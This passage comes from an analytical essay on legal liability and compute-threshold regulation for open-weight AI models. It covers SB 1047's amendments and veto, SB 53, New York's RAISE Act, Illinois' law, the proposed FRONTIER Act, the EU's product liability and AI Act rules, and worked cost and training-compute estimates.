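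The width of that range depends on how much more other people gain from the open version than from the closed one. If they gained the same $80 million from either version, the company's choice would always match society's. Closed models also benefit people other than their developers, so the argument supports special treatment for open weights only to the extent that open models benefit others more.

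Removing liability would correct the choice but also remove the reason to be careful. Suppose the company could spend another $8 million on testing and filtering to cut the chance of misuse of the open model from 6% to 3%, preventing $30 million of expected harm. A company that had to pay for the harm would spend the $8 million, but a company with complete immunity would have no financial reason to do so. A public subsidy for open models could reward their benefit without reducing the incentive to prevent harm, although a government would have to choose which models to support.

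A negligence rule solves part of the problem, because a developer that took reasonable care pays no damages. The company spends the extra $8 million, publishes the weights and earns $47 million, against $45 million for the closed model. (Under Hand's formula, the closed version does not need the precaution, which would prevent only $5 million of harm.) But legal uncertainty can reverse this $2 million advantage. If the company expects a court to misjudge careful conduct more than one time in ten after a harm, it does better to keep the model closed. A vague standard of care can discourage open releases even if no careful developer ever loses a case.

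Liability has the opposite weakness when the developer is poor. A laboratory with $20 million in assets can lose at most $20 million, however many people its model hurts. If the chance of misuse is 6%, the laboratory expects to pay $1.2 million, although the expected harm is $60 million. The $8 million precaution would save it only $600,000, so the laboratory doesn't take the precaution. Economists call a defendant that can't pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof, and every AI company would be judgment-proof for a harm as large as a pandemic.

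In the same market, a rich cloud company can close its model because it has enough money to be worth suing, while a small laboratory keeps publishing with too little testing. An anonymous developer, or a foreign one with no assets that an American court can reach, has even less to fear from a lawsuit. Compulsory insurance would make the small laboratory take more care, but it might also put the laboratory out of business, since an insurer would charge for a risk the public now bears.

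### SB 1047 and its successive texts

California's legislature came closer than any other in the United States to enacting special duties concerning misuse of the most powerful models. Senator Scott Wiener introduced *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) in February 2024. The legislature amended it ten times before passing it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill shows what such a law might require of an open-weight developer, but because it never took effect, it can't show how developers would have responded.

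The bill concerned what it called critical harms, which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. A "covered model" was one large enough to be subject to the bill. The size threshold used the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, performed during training. A "derivative" could be an unmodified copy of a covered model, a modified copy, or a copy combined with other software.

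| | 8 April | 5 June | Mid-June to July | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing | Same | Same |
| Safety standard | "Reasonably exclude" a dangerous capability | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Shutdown duty | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Copies held by the developer or a computing cluster, except under standard licences | All covered models, but only derivatives that the developer controls | Only models and derivatives that the developer controls |
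| Fine-tuning that creates a separate model | None | Over 25% of the original computing | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing over $10 million |

The final text of the California bill required a developer to write a safety plan before training, test the model before release, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. The developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm. Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill. A violation that caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and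 $30 million for a later one. A court could also award damages and issue injunctions.

The Legislature anticipated some ways of avoiding payment. The bill would have voided any contract clause, including one in an open licence, that passed a developer's liability under the bill on to its users. It would also have required courts to hold related companies jointly responsible if they had structured themselves unreasonably to limit liability and this would prevent recovery. That rule would have covered a rich company with a poor subsidiary, but not a developer that was itself poor, though few poor developers can spend $100 million on training one model.

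### The shutdown duty

The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* objected that a developer cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded. The Alliance, whose contributors include IBM and Meta, asked legislators to limit the duties to situations where the developer has control. The bill's April text justified this concern, because it defined a full shutdown to include all copies and derivatives on computers in the possession of "a person", without specifying that the person had to be the developer. An open-weight developer could have met such a duty only by building a remote switch into every copy, and users could probably have removed it. The text exempted models without dangerous capabilities, but the developer had to consider capabilities that experts might add by fine-tuning.

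In June the California Legislature limited the duty to be able to shut a model down to copies held by the original developer or a computing cluster, and excluded models supplied under a standard, non-negotiated licence. Most open-weight licences are of this kind. A redraft later that month was less clear. The analysis of *SB 1047* (2024) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists "a covered model" among the things a developer must be able to shut down, and mentions the developer's control only for derivatives. The committee nevertheless assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain a permanent kill switch.

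In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told critics that SB 1047's shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control and that he had always intended this. a16z replied in August that the bill's text did not match his description. On a literal reading a16z was right, because the wording about control covered only derivatives, not the original covered model. Wiener's claim about his intention may also be true, but a court would have started with the text. The final amendments added "controlled by a developer" to the covered model too, so the bill no longer required developers to shut down copies outside their control, and the objection no longer applied. Legislators returned to shutdown duties in several bills in 2026.

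### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

In a letter of 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) objected instead to how the text defined "reasonable assurance". A developer had to provide reasonable assurance that its model and derivatives would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the only explanation in the text was that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The three organisations asked for a better definition and compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to type a ransom note.

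The complaint about vagueness was fair, and two weeks later the Legislature replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", which courts have applied in negligence cases for more than a century. It also listed factors for courts to consider, such as the quality of the developer's safety plan and whether the developer followed it. Midha's version of the objection was much less accurate. He said developers would have to prove that nobody could possibly use their models for the listed harms, but the Legislature had already written that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

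The word processor is a poor comparison for the harms in the bill because it doesn't make a criminal better at crime, whereas SB 1047 applied only if a model "caused or materially enabled" a critical harm. The final text also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, written after the August amendments, explains that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer. Developers could point to information in a library or from a smaller model, but not to information from another covered model, so they could not defend a dangerous release by saying that a competitor had already released something similar.

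The reasonable care standard might still have disadvantaged open-weight developers. One consideration was whether a developer's safety plan was worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. Many of those developers would have been closed, so a court could have found an open-weight developer's plan inferior because it lacked measures that are impossible once a model has been downloaded. The Legislature did not tell courts to compare open-weight developers only with each other.

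### Fine-tuning and derivative models

a16z claimed that anybody who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, including start-ups that build on open models. This misread the bill. A modified copy counted as a derivative, but the duties fell on developers, and a person who fine-tuned a model became a developer only by using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. a16z was right that this fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost, and the August amendments added one of $10 million. Its claim that at least three existing models already exceeded the threshold was wrong. It counted models such as Llama 3.1 405B because of the total computing used to train them, whereas the threshold concerned computing used to fine-tune a model that was already covered.

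The firm also argued that early-stage AI start-ups routinely exceeded the $100 million threshold for a covered model, noting that many had raised more than that from investors. But the threshold applied to spending on computing for a single model, not to a company's total funding, so few start-ups would have been covered at first. The argument was stronger for later years, because from 2027 officials could have lowered the FLOP threshold, though not the dollar threshold.

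In April, the bill required a model's original developer to have reasonable safeguards to stop people from using the model to create a derivative that caused a critical harm. Midha compared this to making a car manufacturer pay for every accident caused by a driver who has modified the car. The Legislature later narrowed the duty to reasonable care but did not grant the AI Alliance's request to limit it to derivatives within the developer's control. The developer also had to test for the effects of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

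Suppose a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, but its safeguards normally prevent this. Under SB 1047, a closed developer could perhaps have released it with careful monitoring. An open-weight developer would have had to assume that somebody would strip the safeguards, and so might have had no lawful way to release it. For such models, the bill would have worked much like a ban on publishing weights, even though it did not mention them. For a model without dangerous capabilities, stripping the safeguards would have mattered little, and open and closed developers would have had nearly the same duties.

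The final definition of a derivative also had a drafting problem. It covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy whose safeguards somebody had removed for $200. The unsigned summary describes a derivative as any copy or modified version, which suggests that the exclusion was a mistake. An open-weight developer would have raised the exclusion in court. The Attorney General could have answered that the developer still had to take care over the original model and test what happened when people modified it.

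### New liability and the small developer

Wiener and a16z also disagreed about whether the bill created new liability. Wiener pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model had cost to train. He called the liability under SB 1047 much narrower, because only the Attorney General could sue, and only after a catastrophe. a16z answered that existing liability was limited, since courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss when the parties have a contract. That limit would not protect the company in the hospital example, where a person died and the family had no contract.

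The bill would have let the Attorney General sue a developer for failing to follow the required procedures, which ordinary negligence law does not do, and would have based the penalty on training costs rather than the victim's loss. Contrary to Wiener's claim, the Attorney General would not have had to wait for a catastrophe, since the committee's June analysis already listed an "imminent risk or threat to public safety" as sufficient. But Wiener was right that a start-up below the thresholds would have faced no new duties as a developer, though it would have remained exposed to ordinary lawsuits.

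a16z's complaint about criminal liability had some basis at the time. The July text required an officer to sign a statement about the model's risks under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake about a model would not send anyone to prison. The Legislature removed the penalty in August.

Large technology companies' resistance to SB 1047 makes it less plausible that they designed the bill to exclude open-weight developers. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Google opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, Meta had concerns and IBM opposed it outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple either lobbied against it or belonged to trade groups that did, though, as Transformer warned, members do not always share a trade group's position. a16z and the start-up investor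 Y Combinator said the bill would protect incumbents, but both owned stakes in OpenAI. Incumbents can benefit from a rule they oppose, so their resistance doesn't show that SB 1047 would have left competition unharmed.

### Andrew Ng's objection and the veto

Mozilla (2024) named Andrew Ng, who co-founded the education company Coursera and the research group Google Brain, among the bill's prominent critics. Ng made the more basic objection that safety is a property of applications, not of the underlying technology. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and he thought manufacturers would stop making useful motors if they had to pay for every harmful use. The AI Alliance likewise asked legislators to regulate how people use models, especially where public safety is at stake.

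Wiener could not resolve this objection with an amendment, because the bill's purpose was to regulate developers. But the bill did answer part of it. A motor manufacturer has no practical way to learn which buyer is building a bomb, but an AI developer can test before release whether its model gives substantial help with a biological weapon. SB 1047 made developers responsible for taking care over that kind of risk, not for every harmful use. Ng's argument is strongest when a capability is equally useful for good and bad purposes. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps hospitals as well as attackers, and the developer cannot determine which use will dominate by testing the model alone.

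After the Legislature passed the amended SB 1047, Mozilla still warned that it would seriously harm open source. Newsom then vetoed the bill. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. He also said it ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting or uses sensitive data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A law that addressed his first objection could cover small models, which many more open-weight developers can afford to train. California and New York later returned to thresholds based on training compute.

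### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has enacted broader liability rules, but exempts some open-source developers from them. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data caused by a defect in its product, even if the manufacturer was careful. If the technology is so complex that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove the case, a court can in some circumstances presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the compensation the manufacturer owes the victim.

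A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, which courts judge partly by its reasonably foreseeable use. The family of the hospital patient might argue that a model is defective if anyone can remove its safeguards for a few hundred dollars. The developer would reply that people are not entitled to expect a general-purpose tool to remain safe after a criminal has rebuilt it. The new rules do not yet apply, so European judges have not been able to settle the question.

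The exemption covers free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A non-profit research group that publishes a model free of charge under a permissive licence has a strong claim to this protection. A company that charges for its software does not, and neither does one that supplies it in exchange for personal data, unless the data is used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. Nvidia and Alibaba are harder cases, because they give models away partly to sell chips and cloud services. Llama's cap on user numbers may disqualify it from the exemption, as under the AI Act.

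A company that builds an exempt model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects. A business that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it on the market also becomes a manufacturer. Gomes therefore assigns product liability to those who deploy modified models. This works well when the modifier is a medical software company with assets and insurance, but it does not help the hospital patient's family, who still can't find the stranger responsible.

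The exemption removes much of the direct burden on non-commercial developers, but it may reduce demand for their models. A software company that builds on a free model bears the cost of the model's defects alone, while a commercial supplier of a closed model may agree to share that cost. Some companies will therefore pay more for the closed model, and others will buy a hosted open-weight model from a cloud provider that offers similar protection. Hosting keeps open weights in the market, but providers that can afford to cover the liability gain part of the benefit of the model being free.

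### Liability shields

A liability shield is a law that protects a defendant from claims that courts would otherwise hear. Midha proposes one without conditions. Congress gave American gun makers something close to this in 2005, when it blocked most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, except in cases involving defective guns or sellers that knowingly break the law. A similar shield for AI would encourage open releases, but it would also leave the patient's family without compensation and make expensive precautions unprofitable.

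A tiered shield bases protection on how dangerous the model is and how its developer behaves. Non-commercial developers of weak models might receive full immunity, roughly as the EU exemption provides for product liability. A developer of a stronger model might be protected only after outside testing, and nobody would be immune for recklessness. This could reduce the uncertainty that pushes careful developers towards closed models. If the cloud company in the earlier example fears a wrong verdict one time in five, it earns $41 million by publishing and $43 million by staying closed. A shield for carefully tested models removes that fear, so the company again earns more by publishing, $47 million against $45 million.

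American legislators have proposed shields with conditions of this kind. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis the same year, would have protected developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their products, provided the developers published technical information about the models. The RISE Act would not have covered the hospital attack, because the stranger was not a professional serving a client. Certification could have covered it, but a certifier of open weights would have to judge what the model can do after a stranger has modified it. Developers who can choose their certifier may also pick the least demanding one.

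Shielding developers from liability leaves someone else to bear the loss. In 1986 the United States addressed this problem for vaccines by limiting lawsuits against manufacturers and paying injured people from a fund, financed by a tax on each dose. The arrangement suits products whose makers capture only part of the benefit, so it looks promising for open models. The tax would be difficult to adapt because, although a government could charge closed developers and commercial hosts according to use, nobody can count how often people run a downloaded model on their own computers.

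## Rules triggered by training compute, spending or revenue

Exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law on the same subject. It requires developers of very large models to publish information about the models and report serious incidents. It does not make them liable for what other people do with a model, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and a bipartisan bill in Congress would replace all three with a federal law.

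These laws and the EU's AI Act apply to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and the American laws add tests of revenue or spending. This gives developers more certainty than negligence law does, because a company can usually calculate before training whether a law will cover its model. Critics object that the thresholds will cover small companies as computing gets cheaper, or that officials will change them. Supporters answer that the expensive duties apply only to companies with a lot of revenue. This is mostly true of the American laws, but the AI Act has no revenue test.

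### Estimating training compute

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. To process one token, a computer multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took an estimated 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations. The same calculation gives 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

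Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process each token, and only those active parameters count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Counting all 671 billion would give a figure 18 times too high and put the model above the threshold.

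The table applies the formula to figures that developers published for open-weight models in 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US laws)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
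| Meta's Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| AI2's OLMo 2 32B | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | No | No |

The formula leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and learns from their scores. Developers now do a lot of this after the main training run. The American laws count it towards the total, so a model just below a threshold after its main run could cross it during reinforcement learning.

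Reaching a threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million in chip rental, and reaching 10^25 would cost about $14 million. These estimates assume a price of $2 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. They cover only the final run, not salaries, data or failed experiments.

### Who is covered and what they owe

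| Law | Status | Who is covered | Basic duties | Further duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Technical documentation, information for downstream firms, copyright policy, summary of training data (open-source models owe only the last two) | Above 10^25 FLOP: notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft. No open-source exemption |
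| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 15 days | Annual revenue above $500 million: published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, quarterly reports on internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | Annual revenue above $500 million: as in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
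| Illinois' SB 315 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California | As in New York | Annual revenue above $500 million: as in California, plus a disclosure statement, a fee and an annual independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in a House committee in September 2026 | As in California | As in New York | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion: framework, annual audit, registration and fee. Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion: a licensed verifier as well |

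The three state laws share most of their wording. All of them concern "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers will offer such models in those states anyway.

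SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a short basic transparency report that gives the developer's website and contact details and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Most open-weight developers already publish such facts on a page called a model card, which the law accepts as the report. The framework required of large developers takes more work. It must explain how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must then follow the framework.

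Illinois was the first state to add a compulsory audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

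The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a similar audit of companies it defines as large and a tougher review of those it defines as very large. The auditor would check whether a company has followed its own framework. For a very large company, an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, would also judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would report at least every six months, and the company would have 14 days to explain how it will carry out any recommended corrections.

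Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risk, and it targets the three state laws. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in mid-September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said a floor vote on the wider AI package was possible in December.

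### Europe's exemption and where it ends

The European rules start at a much lower level of training compute. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Every model in the first table took more than that to train, including the one from the non-profit AI2.

The exemption spares most open-source developers the technical documentation. Muse Glimmer likely qualifies because it has an Apache 2.0 licence. Kimi K3 probably does not, because Moonshot requires large companies that sell access to the model to agree to separate terms. The exemption matters less than its critics and supporters tend to assume, because developers that publish their weights usually publish much of the technical information too, and they must still describe their training data, which many companies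 would rather keep secret.

The exemption does not cover models that present "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The open-source developer of such a model must meet the same requirements as a closed one, including adversarial testing and a plan to reduce the risks. It can argue to the Commission that its model does not present systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk if its capabilities or reach justify it.

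This threshold does not depend on revenue, so a start-up that rents $14 million of computing can reach it even if it has no customers. The Commission considers a company's size when deciding how it should comply, but a small company does not regain the exemption because of its size.

The Act is more lenient toward companies that build on someone else's model. For Llama 3.1 405B, the one-third threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $18 million at the rental price above. For DeepSeek-V3, it would be only 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $1.5 million. The threshold is therefore lowest for the most efficiently trained models, though typical fine-tuning still costs far less than either amount. A company that crosses the threshold must meet the ordinary duties only for its own changes. But if the model presents systemic risk, as the Act presumes of Llama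 3.1 405B, the company must also meet the systemic-risk duties.

California and New York are clearer still about people who modify existing models. A person becomes a frontier developer there only by using, or intending to use, more than 10^26 operations of their own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that New York does not cover companies that only use, host or license other developers' models, or build applications on them. This exempts the many small hosts that compete with closed developers on price. The Illinois and federal texts omit the requirement about the person's own use and count the original training run in a model's total, so somebody could argue that a start-up becomes a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning a downloaded frontier model. A court would probably reject that reading, but Congress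 could rule it out by using California's wording.

### Which open-weight developers the laws reach

The Meta and Nvidia models in the table are above the EU's systemic-risk line, though the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025. Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, is probably above it too. It has 123 billion parameters, so it would have crossed the line after 13.6 trillion training tokens, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and OLMo 2 are below the line on their published figures, but their successors may cross it. For example, a model with 60 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would need 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

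No model in the table reaches the American threshold, but the American laws cover any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations, even if it keeps that model closed. OpenAI and Google, which publish small open-weight models alongside their closed flagships, are almost certainly covered. Meta probably is too because of Muse Spark, although it has not published how much compute it used to train that model. Alibaba and Nvidia have far more than $500 million in revenue, so each becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model above the threshold. AI2 and EleutherAI are outside the American laws, and DeepSeek and Moonshot are too, based on the figures above.

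Under the FRONTIER Act, Meta, Google and OpenAI would also be large enough to need a licensed verifier. Nvidia might be too. If it spreads its planned $26 billion for open-weight models evenly over five years, it will spend $15.6 billion in any three years, well above the $10 billion threshold.

Even these companies have to publish a transparency report only for a model that is itself above the threshold. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and would have needed more than 550 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. None of the American laws therefore requires Meta to publish a report when it releases a small model.

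The original version of New York's RAISE Act also covered some small models. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it applied to a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the smaller one cost more than $5 million, and it defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. The final version keeps neither test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The revenue test is less likely to cover an independent open-weight laboratory, which can raise and spend a great deal of money while earning little because it gives its main product away.

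### What $2 million a year does to a small company

Suppose the staff, audits and reports required by one of these laws cost $2 million a year, whatever the size of the company. That is 4% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 million and 0.01% for one that brings in $20 billion. If each would otherwise keep 10% of its revenue as profit, compliance would take 40% of the smaller company's profit and 0.1% of the larger one's. This is the strongest form of a16z's complaint about rules written for Big Tech.

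Under the state laws, however, the company with $50 million does not owe the $2 million. If it has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP at all, it must publish the short transparency report, report incidents and be honest about catastrophic risk. The expensive duties begin at $500 million in revenue, of which $2 million is 0.4%. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. According to a later analysis by the same committee, subsequent amendments to the bill raised the figure to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

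The federal bill is harder on start-ups that have a lot of money but few sales. The June 2026 discussion draft would have set the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bill lowered it to $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, and $2 million in yearly compliance costs would be 12% of that. But the company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI in the same three years, so compliance would take about 0.6% of its yearly AI budget. Investors who have put up $1 billion can pay for an audit, though the expense will be a bigger burden for the company than for Meta.

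A compulsory framework favours the incumbents. When it passed SB 53, the California Legislature noted that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, so the law added little to their costs. A newcomer that grows past $500 million in annual revenue has to write its own and staff it. This resembles the mandatory product standard in Salop and Scheffman's paper, which burdens rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing. But $2 million is too little to exclude anyone who can train a frontier model, since renting the compute for one training run costs more than 50 times as much.

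Fines could hurt more than paperwork. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50 (2026), and Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* gives the same amounts for Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A company that published an inadequate report and took 30 days to fix it could therefore be fined $30 million, which would be small for Google but could bankrupt a start-up. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €50 million in turnover could be fined 30% of it. A sensible regulator would not fine a small laboratory the maximum for a late form, but a cautious lawyer there would still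 have to mention these maximums before a release.

### Future start-ups and cheaper computing

The American thresholds now cover few models, but they will cover more. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run of that size that costs $140 million today will cost $35 million in four years, an amount many start-ups have.

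So the critics are right that a fixed compute threshold will reach start-ups. In the three states, this means more start-ups will have to publish model cards and report serious incidents. They will not have to write frameworks or undergo audits until they earn more than $500 million a year. A start-up controlled by a bigger company may have to do so sooner, because the revenue tests include affiliates' revenue. Selling a minority stake to Google or Nvidia would not normally make a start-up an affiliate.

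The critics have a better case in Europe. Under the same assumption about prices, the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP falls from $14 million to $3.5 million, and every open-source developer that reaches that threshold loses the exemption. If the threshold stayed the same, it could cover university consortia by 2030. The Commission can raise the threshold, and the Act requires it to take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

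A fixed threshold can also miss models that legislators would want to cover, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the training computation of Llama 3.1 405B and did better on many of the standard tests that DeepSeek reported. This trend favours open-weight challengers, because the most efficient of them stay below the thresholds while closed laboratories with very large computing budgets exceed them. It also weakens the safety case for the thresholds, since a dangerous ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today may need much less in a few years.

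California's legislators anticipated this and wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be necessary. Small open-weight developers can rely on the revenue test for now, but legislators may not always want to keep it.

### Who can move the lines

SB 1047 would have let officials lower its compute threshold starting in 2027. Later American laws give officials less power. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators replaced that with a requirement that the state's Department of Technology recommend changes every year from January 2027. The department must consider the views of the open-source community, among others, and only the Legislature can act on its recommendations. New York and Illinois also ask an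 agency to recommend updates. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years and could only raise them.

The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also designate individual models. An open-source developer below 10^25 FLOP therefore can't be certain of keeping the exemption.

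Officials can also make a law more demanding without changing its thresholds. New York's regulator may consider further reporting or publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and it charges large developers for its running costs. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and update them as it thinks necessary. The critics' concern about regulators therefore applies more to what the duties require than to the thresholds. The duties also matter more for open-weight developers, because a company the size of Meta will be above any threshold.

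### Open and closed developers of the same size

If two companies each have $20 billion in revenue and train equally powerful models, but one publishes its weights and the other sells access, some duties are lighter for the open company. California and New York require companies' frameworks to cover the security of unreleased weights, and the FRONTIER Act refers to nonpublic weights, so the open company has no weights to secure under these provisions after release. Most of its transparency report would appear on its model card anyway.

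Incident reporting is harder for open-weight developers. A closed developer can search its records to find out what happened, but an open-weight developer may first hear of an attack from a newspaper. The laws allow for this to some extent, because the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe that it happened. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the New York governor's signing statement, which says that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. An open-weight developer will probably file fewer and less detailed reports than a closed one.

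The federal bill could undo some of this through its definition of a critical safety incident. The state laws count unauthorised modification of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, but the FRONTIER Act drops that condition. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 authorises everyone to modify the model, so no modification would be unauthorised. But Llama's licence forbids certain uses, and a person who fine-tunes the model for a forbidden purpose has arguably modified it without authorisation. On that reading, the developer of a frontier model would have to report each such copy to the government within 72 hours of learning about it, and people might make thousands of them. The bill also lists "loss of control" of a model, without defining the phrase or requiring any injury. Its sponsors surely mean a model that acts outside anyone's control, not one that a stranger has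 downloaded, but they should put that definition in the bill.

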